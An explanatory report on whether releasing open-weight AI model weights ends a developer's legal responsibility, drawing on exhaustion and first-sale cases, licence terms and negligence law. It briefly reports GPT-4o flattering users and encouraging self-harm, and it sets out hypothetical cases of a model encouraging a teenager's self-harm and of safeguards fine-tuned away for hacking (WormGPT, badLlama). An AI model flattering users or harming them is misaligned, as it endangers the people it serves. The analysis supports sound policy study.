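# Does releasing model weights end the developer's responsibility for downstream use?

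## What does a developer give up, and what does it keep, when it releases model weights?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own or rented computers, and change it. Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have released models this way, as have Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Z.AI. The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that the leading closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo. Open-weight models are also heavily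 used. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), eight of the ten models that processed the most text in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, were open-weight.

Once other people hold copies of the weights, the developer cannot take them back, see how they are used or switch them off. Even those who release such models have not settled whether the developer must still answer for an injury if a copy contributes to it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Z.AI, leave open in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* who bears responsibility when someone modifies a released model for harmful purposes. An answer has to start from what changes at release and what "responsibility" means.

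### Weights and fine-tuning

A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) begins with an example from school algebra, y = 3x + 1. An AI model's weights are numbers like the 3 and the 1, but there are vastly more of them and nobody picked their values. Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has a trillion, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Software converts a user's words into numbers, multiplies those numbers by one grid of weights after another, and converts the result back into words.

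The weights' values come from training. The developer first sets them more or less at random. A learning algorithm then gives the model the beginning of a sentence, compares the model's guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the next guess slightly better. It repeats this over much of the text on the internet. The resulting model can do little except continue a text, so the developer fine-tunes it, which means training it further, for instance on examples of good answers or of refusals to help build weapons.

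Nobody can tell how a model will behave by inspecting its weights, so the developer has to find out by testing. A model's refusals and abilities are stored in the same weights. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model further to add skills or remove safeguards, which takes far less data, money and expertise than training a model from scratch.

### Open weights, open source and hosted models

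Open-weight models differ from open source software, though people often call them "open source". Open source software comes with the human-readable code from which a programmer can rebuild it. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would include the training code and a full account of the training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, asks for such an account, but Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied it. Some developers do release more. A public consortium in Switzerland, for example, published the weights, data and training code of its national model.

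In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) object to dividing AI systems into "open" and "closed". They break a system into eight components, including computing power, data, code, weights and the records of how the system runs, and argue that each can be more or less open. This matters for responsibility because a developer that publishes the weights but withholds the data gives up control over the model while remaining best placed to know what went into it. Anyone who downloads the model has full control of it but only partial knowledge of its origins.

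A hosted model stays on the developer's own servers. Users send it text and get text back through a website or an API (an interface for other software), without getting access to the weights. Some arrangements fall between hosting a model and fully releasing its weights. Under structured access, a developer might give the weights to vetted researchers and offer everyone else only the API. Under staged release, the developer widens access step by step and watches for problems at each stage.

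If another company downloads the weights and offers the model on its own servers, that company, rather than the developer, can monitor and ban the customers who use it there. The company is a downstream actor, a term that covers anyone who modifies, hosts, builds on or uses the weights after release.

### What ends at release

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor use, limit its volume, spot unusual activity, cut off a user, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. A developer that releases weights loses these powers over every downloaded copy but keeps them over any version it still hosts.

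| | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can review requests and look for patterns of abuse | The developer sees nothing unless the holder shares it |
| Access bans | The developer can close an account | The holder goes on running the copy |
| Outside filters | The developer runs them on its servers | The holder can switch them off |
| Updates | The developer changes the model for every user at once | The developer can offer a new version, and each holder decides whether to install it |
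| Recall | The developer can withdraw the model | The developer can take down its download page, but existing copies remain |

Two OpenAI releases illustrate the last two rows. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It also published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts that model's downloads at more than three million a month. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a correction and asked people to install it, but it could not have changed the copies already in use.

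A developer cannot recall released weights by taking down the download page, because people who have copies can pass them on. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, made this point in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Its example was Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral distributed through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator to receive a removal request. The agency also noted that people can run a released model on their own machines without sharing data with the developer. A hospital may want this to protect its patients' privacy, but it also means the developer cannot see when a user is about to make a mistake.

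Hosting a model gives the developer only partial control over its use, though, and releasing the weights does not remove every means of control. Users of hosted models find wordings that get around the safeguards, and some customers have fine-tuned the safeguards away through the developer's own API. Hosts also see only part of what people do with the answers. The largest open models need equipment that few individuals own. NTIA observed that heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where there is someone who can be legally required to stop. This is usually a downstream actor, however, whom the developer can only ask to stop.

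### What the developer decided earlier or still holds

By the time of release, the developer has made most of the choices that shape what others can do with the model. It chose the training data, which Tse and colleagues rate among the most durable safeguards because a later user cannot reactivate an ability the model never learned. That user can still give the model the missing information, however. The developer also chose how thoroughly to test, and whether to test only the model it meant to publish or also the versions a hostile user might make from it.

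A developer also chooses when and how to release its weights. When Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it cited the risk of misuse and let vetted security partners examine the model first. It then widened access through an API, and published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Stanciuc reported that Mistral published the weights of Large 4 after three weeks of additional training had raised its scores in coding and cyber defence. Both companies could have published at another time or not at all. A developer keeps all of these options until it publishes, and then permanently loses some of them because publication cannot be reversed.

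The developer also writes the licence, which sets the terms for others' use of the weights, though these terms can be hard to enforce. The documentation it writes usually includes a model card, which briefly describes the model's technical details, intended uses and test results. A downstream actor deciding whether a model suits medical work, for example, has little information beyond this documentation and its own tests.

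After releasing a model's weights, the developer still controls the download page, or at least its account on someone else's site, and can post a warning there, replace the files or remove them. It can also correct the documentation, publish a repaired version and decide what goes into the next model. These steps can reduce harm, but they don't affect copies whose holders ignore them.

### Four senses of responsibility

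In everyday speech "the developer is responsible" can mean at least four things, and the title question runs them together.

*Moral blame* is a judgement that someone acted badly. *Liability to pay damages* is a legal obligation to compensate an injured person. A *regulatory duty* is something a statute or public authority requires, such as running a test or reporting an accident, backed by the threat of a fine or an order. A *power to control use* is the practical or legal ability to direct what others do with the model or to stop them.

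Blame, legal liability and regulatory duties don't always go together. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The driver may get a ticket, and most people would think the driving blameworthy, but no one can collect damages because no one was hurt. American courts have also held that a passer-by has no duty to rescue a stranger, so a person can deserve blame without owing damages. Under strict product liability, however, the maker of a defective product may have to pay for the harm it causes without proof of fault. Regulatory duties can apply before anyone is harmed. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, including openly licensed ones, to evaluate them and to track and report serious incidents.

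Release takes away most of the fourth thing, the power to control use, but that does not prove that the other three are gone. In American negligence law, for example, the duty to take reasonable care is not based on control over later use. According to an article on Lawfare, a website on law and national security, this general duty does not come from a contract, and a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. Those activities include developing, storing and releasing an AI system, all of which the developer fully controlled. Ramakrishnan also considers ordinary negligence the only kind of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs outside contract) that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today. Whether it covers a particular injury depends on the details of the claim.

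To win damages from a developer for negligence, a person must prove five things, each as more likely than not. The first is that the developer owed that person a *duty* of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to cause harm. The second is *breach*, meaning that the developer was less careful than a reasonable developer would have been. The third is *factual cause*, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the breach. The fourth is that the harm falls within the *scope of liability*, also called proximate cause, meaning that it was not so remote or unforeseeable that holding the developer liable would be unfair. The fifth is *harm* of a kind that courts compensate, typically bodily injury or property damage. American courts often dismiss claims for purely financial loss.

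### Three example cases

This report applies each area of law to three invented cases. In each case, a developer trains a general-purpose language model, fine-tunes it to refuse dangerous requests, and publishes the weights on a public website with a licence and a model card. The injured person has never accepted the licence or dealt with the developer. The developer learns of the events only afterwards.

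In Case A, a parent downloads the model and installs it on the family computer as a general assistant. Nobody fine-tunes it or alters its safeguards. The parent's sixteen-year-old child begins to confide in it. Over several weeks, its replies encourage the teenager to self-harm, and the teenager is seriously injured. Families have sued OpenAI over similar allegations about ChatGPT, but OpenAI hosts ChatGPT and could have changed it or intervened.

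In **Case B, the careless modification**, a university fine-tunes the model on medical records to suggest diagnoses, then gives it to the doctors at its teaching hospital without properly testing the new version. The model suggests the wrong illness for one patient, the doctor relies on it, and the patient gets worse while the real illness goes untreated. Hospitals have reason to try such tools. Nobel and colleagues cite a study in which Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 performed about as well as leading closed models on difficult cases from a Boston teaching hospital. But fine-tuning can also do unintended damage. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which training on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safeguards.

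**Case C: the criminal modification.** A criminal downloads the weights, fine-tunes the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests, and uses it to find weaknesses in a company's network and write code to exploit them. The attack destroys the company's data and damages its equipment. The licence prohibited such use. WormGPT is a precedent for this case too. Criminals built it on the open model GPT-J and used it to write malware and convincing fraudulent emails.

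## If a sale exhausts the seller's rights, does it also end the seller's duties?

A patent owner can stop other people from making, using or selling an invention, and a copyright owner can stop them from copying or distributing a work. Once the owner sells a copy or article, or allows someone else to sell it, the owner loses some of these rights over that particular object. Lawyers call this exhaustion, or first sale in copyright law.

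The exhaustion of a seller's rights is weak support for the view that a developer's responsibility ends when it publishes weights. The developer does look a little like a seller, because the weights have left its hands and other people now decide what to do with them. But exhaustion probably does not apply to most released weights, and where it does, it ends the seller's own claims, not an injured person's claim against the seller.

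### What ends at a sale, and what survives

*Quanta Computer, Inc., et al. v. LG Electronics, Inc.* (2008) concerned LG's patents on ways of handling data inside a computer. LG licensed Intel to make and sell chips that used the patents. In a separate agreement, Intel promised to warn its customers that LG's permission did not extend to combining the chips with other companies' parts. Quanta, a computer maker, received the warning but bought the chips and combined them with other companies' parts anyway. LG sued Quanta for patent infringement. The US Supreme Court ruled against LG because it had authorised Intel to sell the chips, and the sale ended LG's patent rights over them.

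The Court held that selling a product can exhaust a method patent, because a product can embody a method. LG had argued that a method patent should outlast any sale, since nobody can sell a method the way one sells an object. But if method patents were exempt, the Court reasoned, patent lawyers would describe every machine as a method. The sale exhausted LG's patents even though the chips were useless until someone connected them to memory and wiring. Their only reasonable use was to carry out the patented methods, and they already contained everything inventive about those methods, so Quanta added only standard parts. LG had not sued for breach of contract, and the justices expressed no view on whether it could have won damages that way.

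In *Impression Products v. Lexmark International* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that Lexmark's patent rights in a toner cartridge ended when it sold the cartridge, however clear the contract was. Lexmark sold cartridges at full price, or for about a fifth less to customers who signed a contract promising to use the cartridge only once and not to give the empty one to anyone but Lexmark. Other companies acquired the empties, got round a microchip that Lexmark had installed to prevent reuse, and sold the refilled cartridges more cheaply. Lexmark sued them for patent infringement. Under the ruling, Lexmark could still enforce the contract against its own customers, but not against the refillers, who had not signed it.

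The Court treated exhaustion as a limit on the patent itself, so a seller cannot avoid it by announcing that it reserves some rights. The Court had in mind ordinary trade, such as a shop that repairs and resells used cars, which could hardly function if the makers of thousands of parts kept patent claims over every vehicle.

First sale works in much the same way for copyright. In *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons, Inc.* (2013), a student from Thailand asked friends and relatives to buy English-language textbooks in Thai shops, where they were cheap, and mail them to him in the United States, where he resold them at a profit. The publisher, Wiley, had printed a notice in its Asian editions forbidding anyone to take them out of the region, and a jury awarded it $600,000. The US Supreme Court held that first sale also applies to copies lawfully made abroad, so Wiley could no longer control the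 distribution of those copies.

Wiley kept its other rights over the text. Contreras (2022) explains in *First Sale and Exhaustion* that the buyer of a book may lend it to a sister or sell it on eBay, but may not copy it, translate it or adapt it for television.

European law has a similar rule for downloaded software, at least when the customer has paid. Oracle let customers download its database software under a permanent, non-transferable licence. UsedSoft bought licences that Oracle's customers no longer needed and resold them. In *UsedSoft v Oracle* (2012), the Court of Justice of the EU held that granting permanent use of a copy for a fee amounts to selling that copy, even if the customer downloads it. The sale ended Oracle's right to control the copy's distribution, and the new buyer could make the copies needed to run the program.

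According to Agence Europe's *Used licences allow use of downloaded programmes*, this held even where the licence prohibited resale, and it covered the program as Oracle had since corrected and updated it. Oracle kept control over rental, however. Stothers (2012), in *When is Copyright Exhausted by a Software Licence?*, notes that a customer with a licence for several copies also could not split it and sell the part it did not need, a limit that affected part of UsedSoft's business.

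In Tom Kabinet (2019), the same court declined to extend this treatment to e-books. Tom Kabinet, a Dutch company, offered second-hand e-books online. The court classed supplying an e-book by download as communication to the public, not as distribution of a copy. Under the EU's general copyright directive, communicating a work to the public never exhausts the owner's right, so the publishers could still decide who offered their e-books online, even if an earlier reader had paid for permanent use.

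### Would exhaustion apply to weights?

Exhaustion requires a right that can end, and it is uncertain whether copyright protects weights. Even if it does, exhaustion in the United States also requires that the person who downloads the weights own that copy. The Supreme Court explained in *Kirtsaeng* that the present statute protects people who own a copy but not those who lease one, as cinemas once leased films.

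Software companies have used this distinction to their advantage. Contreras reproduces the leading decision, Vernor v. Autodesk (2010). Autodesk supplied its design program on discs under an agreement in which it kept title to every copy, forbade transfers without its consent and restricted how and where customers could use the program. One customer upgraded to a newer version and should then have destroyed its old copies, but it sold them to Timothy Vernor, who resold them on eBay. A federal appeals court held that the customer had been a licensee and had not owned the copies, so Vernor could not rely on first sale either, although he had never agreed to Autodesk's terms.

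In *UsedSoft GmbH v Oracle International Corp*, the European judges refused to let suppliers escape exhaustion merely by calling a contract a licence instead of a sale.

In *Is the License Still the Product?*, Gomulkiewicz (2017) asks whether *Lexmark* put US software licences at risk, since the justices stressed how much patent exhaustion and copyright first sale have in common. He concludes that companies can no longer enforce licences against end users through patent law but can still do so through contract law. He argues that they can probably still use copyright law too, because the first sale rule that Congress wrote is narrower than the judge-made rule for patents, and he urges Congress to settle the point.

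Some open-weight licences let anyone use, change and pass on the model. Under the test from Vernor, a person who downloads weights on those terms looks fairly like an owner, but hardly needs the first sale rule because the licence already gives permission. Other licences restrict uses or transfers. A downloader who wanted to ignore those restrictions would have a reason to invoke the rule, but the restrictions make a court more likely to call that person a licensee.

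In Europe, exhaustion also depends on payment. The Court of Justice of the EU accepted that the download itself could be free, but the customer had to pay a fee for the permanent right to use the program, and that fee had to be meant to reflect the copy's value. Open weights are usually free, so downloading them would usually not meet this condition as the court stated it. It is also debatable whether a file of learned numbers is a "computer program", the only kind of work that the directive in *UsedSoft* covers. If it is not, the general copyright directive applies, and after *Tom Kabinet* an online release probably does not exhaust the developer's rights.

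American law more readily applies the first sale rule to gifts. The US Supreme Court traced the rule to Edward Coke, a seventeenth-century English judge, who wrote that if a man "give or sell" his whole interest in a horse, he cannot forbid the new owner to part with it. The Court also said the modern rule covers copies whose ownership has lawfully passed without a sale. The rule can therefore cover a free download, provided the download transfers ownership of a copy.

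Another obstacle is that people share weights by copying them, so the sender usually still has the model. The closest American decision on patents is Bowman v. Monsanto (2013). Vernon Bowman, a farmer in Indiana, bought soybeans from a grain elevator, expecting many of them to carry Monsanto's patented resistance to a weedkiller. He planted them, sprayed the field with the weedkiller and saved seed from the surviving plants to sow the next year, growing eight crops in all. The Supreme Court agreed that Bowman could have eaten the beans, resold them or fed them to animals, but held that he could not grow new ones, because a sale exhausts the patent only for the particular article sold. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, a patent would lose most of its value after one sale.

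Bowman answered that soybeans replicate by themselves. The Court rejected this "blame-the-bean defense" because he had chosen when to plant, what to spray and which seed to keep. But it limited its ruling to his situation, leaving open cases where a product copies itself outside the buyer's control or where copying is an incidental step in using the product for something else. Running a model may well be a case of the second kind, because a computer has to copy the weights into its memory. Posting the weights online for others to download is closer to what Bowman did when he grew a new crop.

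Under American copyright law, first sale does not let someone pass on a file by copying it, even if they delete the original. ReDigi ran an online market for used music files, and its software removed each file from the seller's computer as the file moved to ReDigi's server. In Capitol Records v. ReDigi (2018), a federal appeals court held that the file on the server was a new copy, and that first sale did not cover making it. Someone who hands over the drive onto which they downloaded a model would avoid this problem, but people seldom share weights that way. Fine-tuning raises a separate problem because it produces an altered version, and the copyright owner keeps the right to adapt a work after first sale.

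Patent rights might end more easily. Like Intel's chips in *Quanta*, weights do nothing until someone combines them with fairly standard equipment. If a developer had patented a method that its model carries out, *Quanta* suggests that selling a copy of the weights could end the developer's patent claims over that copy. The comparison is only partial, though, because Quanta had not changed the chips, whereas many people who download weights fine-tune them. *Bowman* also suggests that the developer would keep its patent claims over any further copies they made.

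A developer may therefore keep more of its legal rights over released weights than Lexmark kept over its cartridges. It gives up mainly the practical ability to enforce them.

### From lost rights to ended duties

Someone who wants to turn exhaustion into a defence for developers has to argue roughly as follows:

1. A seller loses the right to control how later owners use the thing sold.
2. A duty to answer for later use depends on having a right to control that use.
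3. The seller's duty therefore ends with the sale.

The premise that a sale exhausts the seller's rights is doubtful for weights. It is too broad even for printer cartridges, since Lexmark could still enforce its contracts with its first customers. Even if the premise were true, it would not show that the seller's duties end unless those duties depend on rights of control, and the exhaustion cases give no reason to believe that they do.

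Each of those cases was about whether an owner of intellectual property could stop someone from using, reselling or reproducing a product, or collect damages from them. When the owner lost, it lost a claim it would otherwise have had against other people. An injured person's claim against the seller belongs to the injured person, so the seller cannot exhaust it by making a sale.

Selling a cartridge ends Lexmark's patent rights in it, so Lexmark cannot use them to sue a company for refilling it. But if a flaw made the cartridge burst and burn an office worker, the worker's complaint would be that Lexmark made it badly. A judge could decide that complaint without knowing whether Lexmark held any patents, and the Supreme Court could decide the patent dispute without knowing whether the cartridges were safe. Similarly, the company that made the brakes on the used car in the repair shop has no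 patent claim against the shop, but it may still have to pay an injured passenger if the brakes were defective when they left the factory. Since MacPherson v. Buick in 1916, American courts have let people sue a carmaker even if they did not buy from it directly.

If duties depended on rights of control, the makers of most kettles, ladders and loaves of bread would never have owed their customers any care, because they had no patent to assert against a buyer and so no right to control what the buyer did with the product. A drug company's duties would shrink on the day its patent expired, although the pills stayed the same. Product liability law would cover very little, since most product injuries happen after the sale.

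A buyer can acquire duties without the seller losing any. A driver's duty to take care on the road, for example, doesn't remove the brake manufacturer's duty to take care in the factory. A defender of the argument might reply that if the buyer gets the freedom to use the thing, perhaps the buyer should also take on the responsibility for it. The US Supreme Court described a sold article as the buyer's private property, with the rights and benefits that come with ownership. The defender is right that buyers have responsibilities. The university in Case B chose to fine-tune the model and give it to doctors without proper testing, and it has its own duties to the patient, but these don't by themselves remove any duties the developer has.

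Courts' reasons for exhaustion also do not support ending the seller's duties. In *Kirtsaeng*, the US Supreme Court said that the rule leaves buyers free to compete when they resell, and spares judges from enforcing restrictions on goods that are hard to trace. In *Bowman* it added that a patent owner has already received its reward for the article it sold. These reasons support letting the refiller and the textbook reseller trade, which they can do whether or not the original seller has to compensate people its products injure. The point about reward fits open weights poorly, because a developer that gives a model away is not paid for it.

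In all three example cases, the developer's rights over the model do not decide the injured party's complaint. In Case A, the parent installed the model without changing it, and the injured teenager's complaint concerns how the developer trained and tested it. Whether the parent could lawfully have passed that copy to a neighbour is irrelevant. In Case B, copyright law might determine whether the developer can object to the university's altered version, but the outcome would neither help nor hurt the patient. In Case C, the developer may have a claim against the criminal for breaking the licence. The company whose equipment was damaged has a separate complaint against the developer and still has to prove every element of it.

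### Powers that the law takes away

The comparison does support a narrower point, that judges have a reason not to hold a seller liable for failing to use a power the law denies it. Suppose a company carelessly refills a non-defective Lexmark cartridge, which then bursts and injures someone. The injured person argues that Lexmark should have prevented this by suing the refiller for patent infringement. Since 2017, Lexmark would have lost that lawsuit. It would be unfair to hold Lexmark liable for not stopping a refiller it had no patent right to stop.

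A developer could use the same reasoning if a court found that it had no right to restrict what people did with their copies. An injured person could not then fairly blame the developer for failing to enforce such a right. This might help a developer that published its weights under a licence allowing every use. But the developer wrote that licence and could have chosen another, whereas no wording in Lexmark's contracts could have preserved its patent rights after the sale.

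The reasoning also excuses only a seller's failure to do things after the sale that would have required a right over someone else's copy. It does not excuse careless training or inadequate testing, which happened while the developer still had the only copies. It also does not excuse silence about a fault discovered later, because the developer needs no rights over other people's copies to post a warning or correct a model card.

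In Case C, moreover, the law had not taken the developer's power away. The licence prohibited the attack, and the developer may well have been entitled to object. But it did not know who the criminal was or what the criminal was doing, and could not have switched off the copy if it had known. The developer helped cause this practical inability by publishing the weights. Whether the inability should count in its favour depends on how a duty of care relates to control in general, and a court cannot settle that from cases about who may refill a cartridge or resell a textbook.

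## Can a licence control later use or shift liability away from the developer?

Developers attach licences to released weights to restrict how people use the model and to avoid paying for harm it causes. These aims need to be considered separately. For example, a ban on writing malware may not stop any criminals, but it may still matter if a victim sues and the court considers what misuse the developer expected.

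### What common licences allow and forbid

Programmers used the MIT licence and Apache 2.0 for ordinary software long before anyone applied them to weights. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0. Both licences let anyone use, change and pass on the work for any purpose, as long as copies carry the required notices.

Responsible-AI licences, or RAILs, list forbidden uses. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) quotes the RAIL that came with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, which bars people from using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". Anyone who passes the model on must impose the same bans on the next user.

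Meta's September 2024 licence for Llama 3.2 combines a list of prohibited uses with commercial terms. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma note in *Open-Access AI* (2024) that companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta. The licence's use policy also forbids intentionally removing the model's safety measures.

| | MIT | Apache 2.0 | Stable Diffusion's RAIL | Llama 3.2 |
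|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties when passing on a copy | Keep the notice and licence text | Keep notices and mark changed files | Keep notices, mark changed files and impose the same use bans | Keep notices, display "Built with Llama" and start the names of derived models with "Llama" |
| Forbidden uses | None listed | None listed | A list that includes medical advice | A list that includes malware and military use |
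| Promises about quality | None ("as is") | None ("as is") | None ("as is") | None ("as is") |
| Developer's liability to the user | Excluded | Excluded, unless the law requires otherwise | Excluded, unless the law requires otherwise | Excluded for lost profits and indirect losses |
| Promise to cover the developer's losses | None | Only from people who offer their own warranty when passing it on | Only from people who offer their own warranty when passing it on | Users cover other people's claims arising from their use |

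### Conditions and promises

A developer's remedy for a broken licence term depends on whether the term is a condition or a promise, which American lawyers also call a covenant. If permission to copy the work depended on the term, it is a condition, and a user who breaks it may have infringed copyright. If the term is only a promise, the developer can sue only for breach of contract.

A copyright owner can ask for an injunction (a court order to stop), the infringer's profits and often statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. For a broken promise, a court usually awards only enough money to put the developer where it would have been had the user kept the promise. *Against Copyright Customization* (Rub, 2022) illustrates the difference with a font that Goldman Sachs gave away in 2020 under a licence that forbade using it to disparage the bank. As a promise, this term was worth almost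 nothing to the bank, which could hardly prove that disparaging remarks written in the font had caused it a loss. If the term had been a condition, breaking it would have infringed copyright, and the bank could have sought up to $150,000 in statutory damages. A developer that gives away weights would have similar trouble proving a loss.

The leading case on free licences concerned software for programming the chips in model locomotives, published by a volunteer project that Robert Jacobsen ran. Anyone could download, change and redistribute the software, provided that they kept the authors' names and the copyright notices and described their changes. Jacobsen accused Matthew Katzer, who sold a competing product, of copying files from the project without meeting any of these conditions. A trial judge treated the missing notices as at most a breach of contract and refused an injunction.

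The appeals court disagreed in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*. Judge Hochberg (2008) pointed to the words "provided that", which usually create a condition under California law. Katzer argued that Jacobsen had no economic interest to protect because the software was free. Hochberg answered that the notices brought new contributors to the project, and that a court should respect a developer's choice to ask for compliance with the licence instead of money. Both sides conceded that contract damages might be impossible to calculate, so the terms could have meant very little without the possibility of an injunction. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether to grant one.

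A dispute over the online game World of Warcraft limited what a licence condition can cover. Michael Donnelly sold about 120,000 licences for Glider, a program that played the game's early levels automatically. The game's owner, Blizzard, banned such programs in its terms of use and said it was spending $940,000 a year on complaints about them. It argued that Glider's users infringed its copyright and that Donnelly's company, MDY, was liable for helping them.

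Judge Callahan (2010), in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment*, held that the ban on bots was only a promise, because nothing in the terms made permission to play depend on it and the governing law favoured reading unclear terms as promises. Callahan also held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the breach involves a right the law reserves to the copyright owner, such as copying or distribution. If a publisher lets someone make one copy of a book but forbids them to read the last ten pages, making a hundred copies infringes copyright, while reading those pages only breaches the contract.

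A computer copies a game into its memory whenever someone plays, so Blizzard could point to one kind of copying. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions versus Contract Covenants* (2011), the judges did not accept that this copying was enough for copyright infringement. If they had, any software company could have turned conduct it disliked into infringement.

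Running a language model also copies the weights into memory, so a ban on writing malware would probably count as a promise under this test, even if the licence introduced it with "provided that". Apache's rule about marking changed files is much closer to the terms the court enforced in *Jacobsen*. The ban on removing Llama's safeguards may also pass, since fine-tuning alters the weights and copyright owners normally control alterations. These are only predictions, and Rub's study of 46 cases that applied the *MDY* test found that judges had not arrived at clear criteria.

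### Does copyright protect weights?

A developer can sue for copyright infringement only if copyright protects the weights, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that it does. American copyright requires a human author. In its 2023 guidance on AI-generated material, the US Copyright Office asked whether a human had exercised "creative control" over the work. Developers choose the training data and methods, but an algorithm sets the individual weights. Copyright also does not cover procedures or methods of operation, and weights are arguably the procedure by which a model turns inputs into outputs.

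A developer could reply that people also receive ordinary software in a form they can't read. In 1983 a federal appeals court held that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs. People who download weights also copy the whole file, much as a software pirate copies a program. Henderson and Lemley distinguish the two because object code translates something a programmer wrote by hand, while nobody wrote the weights.

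The developer might instead claim copyright in its selection of training data. Selecting most of the public web is not very creative, and it is unclear how much of any selection survives training. A small set of hand-picked examples might support a better claim, but perhaps only over those choices. A developer could also argue that the weights contain passages of its own protected writing, but this could weaken its defence against authors who say the weights contain theirs.

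Developers have a better claim to the software that runs a model than to the weights, but that claim gives them little control because users can run the same weights with other software. European law, unlike US law, also grants a separate right in databases that required substantial investment, but it is unsettled whether weights qualify.

### Did the downloader agree to anything?

If copyright does not protect the weights, people need no permission to copy them. The licence can then bind people only as a contract, which requires their agreement.

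Clicking "I accept" normally counts as agreement in American courts, but terms merely posted on a website often do not bind its users. Meta requires a click from people who download Llama from its official page. But other people re-upload models with the licence changed or missing, and some websites let visitors use a model without showing them any terms. Henderson and Lemley point out that these later users have no contract with the developer. The developer may have a claim against a re-uploader who had promised to pass on the terms, but that promise does not bind everyone who downloads the new copy.

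Developers can fix part of this by showing their terms clearly and requiring a click. Jacobsen managed without a click, using files that referred readers to a document containing the licence. But he also had a copyright, which he could assert against people he had no contract with.

Even someone who clicked "I accept" could argue pre-emption, meaning that federal copyright law overrides the contract. States may not create their own equivalents of copyright, even for material that Congress chose to leave unprotected. The developer could therefore face this argument even though its copyright claim is weak.

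American courts disagree about when copyright law overrides contract terms that restrict copying. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), one federal appeals court reasoned that a contract differs from copyright because it binds only the people who make it. Another rejected a claim by Genius, a website whose users transcribe song lyrics, that Google had broken its terms by copying the transcriptions. The court saw this as a copyright claim brought as a contract claim. In 2024 William Alsup, a trial judge in California, dismissed the social network X's claims over the copying and sale of public posts, reasoning that allowing them would let X create a private copyright system through its terms of use.

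Henderson and Lemley expect bans on training competing models to fare worst under these rulings. They give bans on harmful uses a better chance, since these protect the public more than they restrict copying. *MDY* supports this view. The court held that copyright law did not override contractual promises that have no equivalent in copyright, and it sent to trial Blizzard's claim that MDY had interfered with its players' contracts. A ban on malware may therefore survive because it has so little to do with copying, but for the same reason it probably supports only a contract claim, which offers weaker remedies than a copyright claim.

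### Enforcement against real users

Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some at a People's Liberation Army institute, had built a chatbot for military use on one of Meta's early Llama models. Meta called any use by the Chinese military unauthorised. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives this alleged use as an example of how little the licence terms of open-weight models can do.

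To win a contract case, Meta would have had to show that the researchers had accepted its terms, find a court whose orders they would obey, and prove that their use of a free model had caused it a loss. These difficulties don't show that the ban was legally invalid. In early 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over a responsible-use term, so judges had not had a chance to decide whether such terms are valid.

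Meta tried to remove unofficial copies of its first Llama model by sending takedown notices to websites hosting them, but gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices. Someone published "badLlama", a version with the safeguards removed, which Nobel and colleagues think plausibly broke Meta's licence.

Public authorities can act against misuse without relying on the licence. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures ban harmful uses than rely on companies' terms, though they favour enforcing some narrow bans in those terms.

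California's AI Transparency Act nonetheless relies partly on licences. The companies it covers must require their licensees to keep a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. If a company learns that a licensee has disabled this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. But if the weights are open, the former licensee still has a working copy.

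Licences influence people who want to stay within the law. A company may obey a term that might not be enforceable to avoid a lawsuit it would probably win. A licence can therefore reduce the risk from a careless hospital, but not from a criminal.

### "As is" and its limits

A developer can benefit from a disclaimer without having to track anyone down, because it can cite the clause if a licensee sues.

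"As is" means the developer makes no promise about quality. In American sales law, the words usually remove the implied promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. A limitation clause goes further and excludes some or all of the damages a licensee could claim, sometimes including those for negligence. Suppose a start-up builds a customer-service assistant on a free model and loses business when the assistant gives customers false information. If the start-up accepted a licence with these terms, it will probably bear the loss itself.

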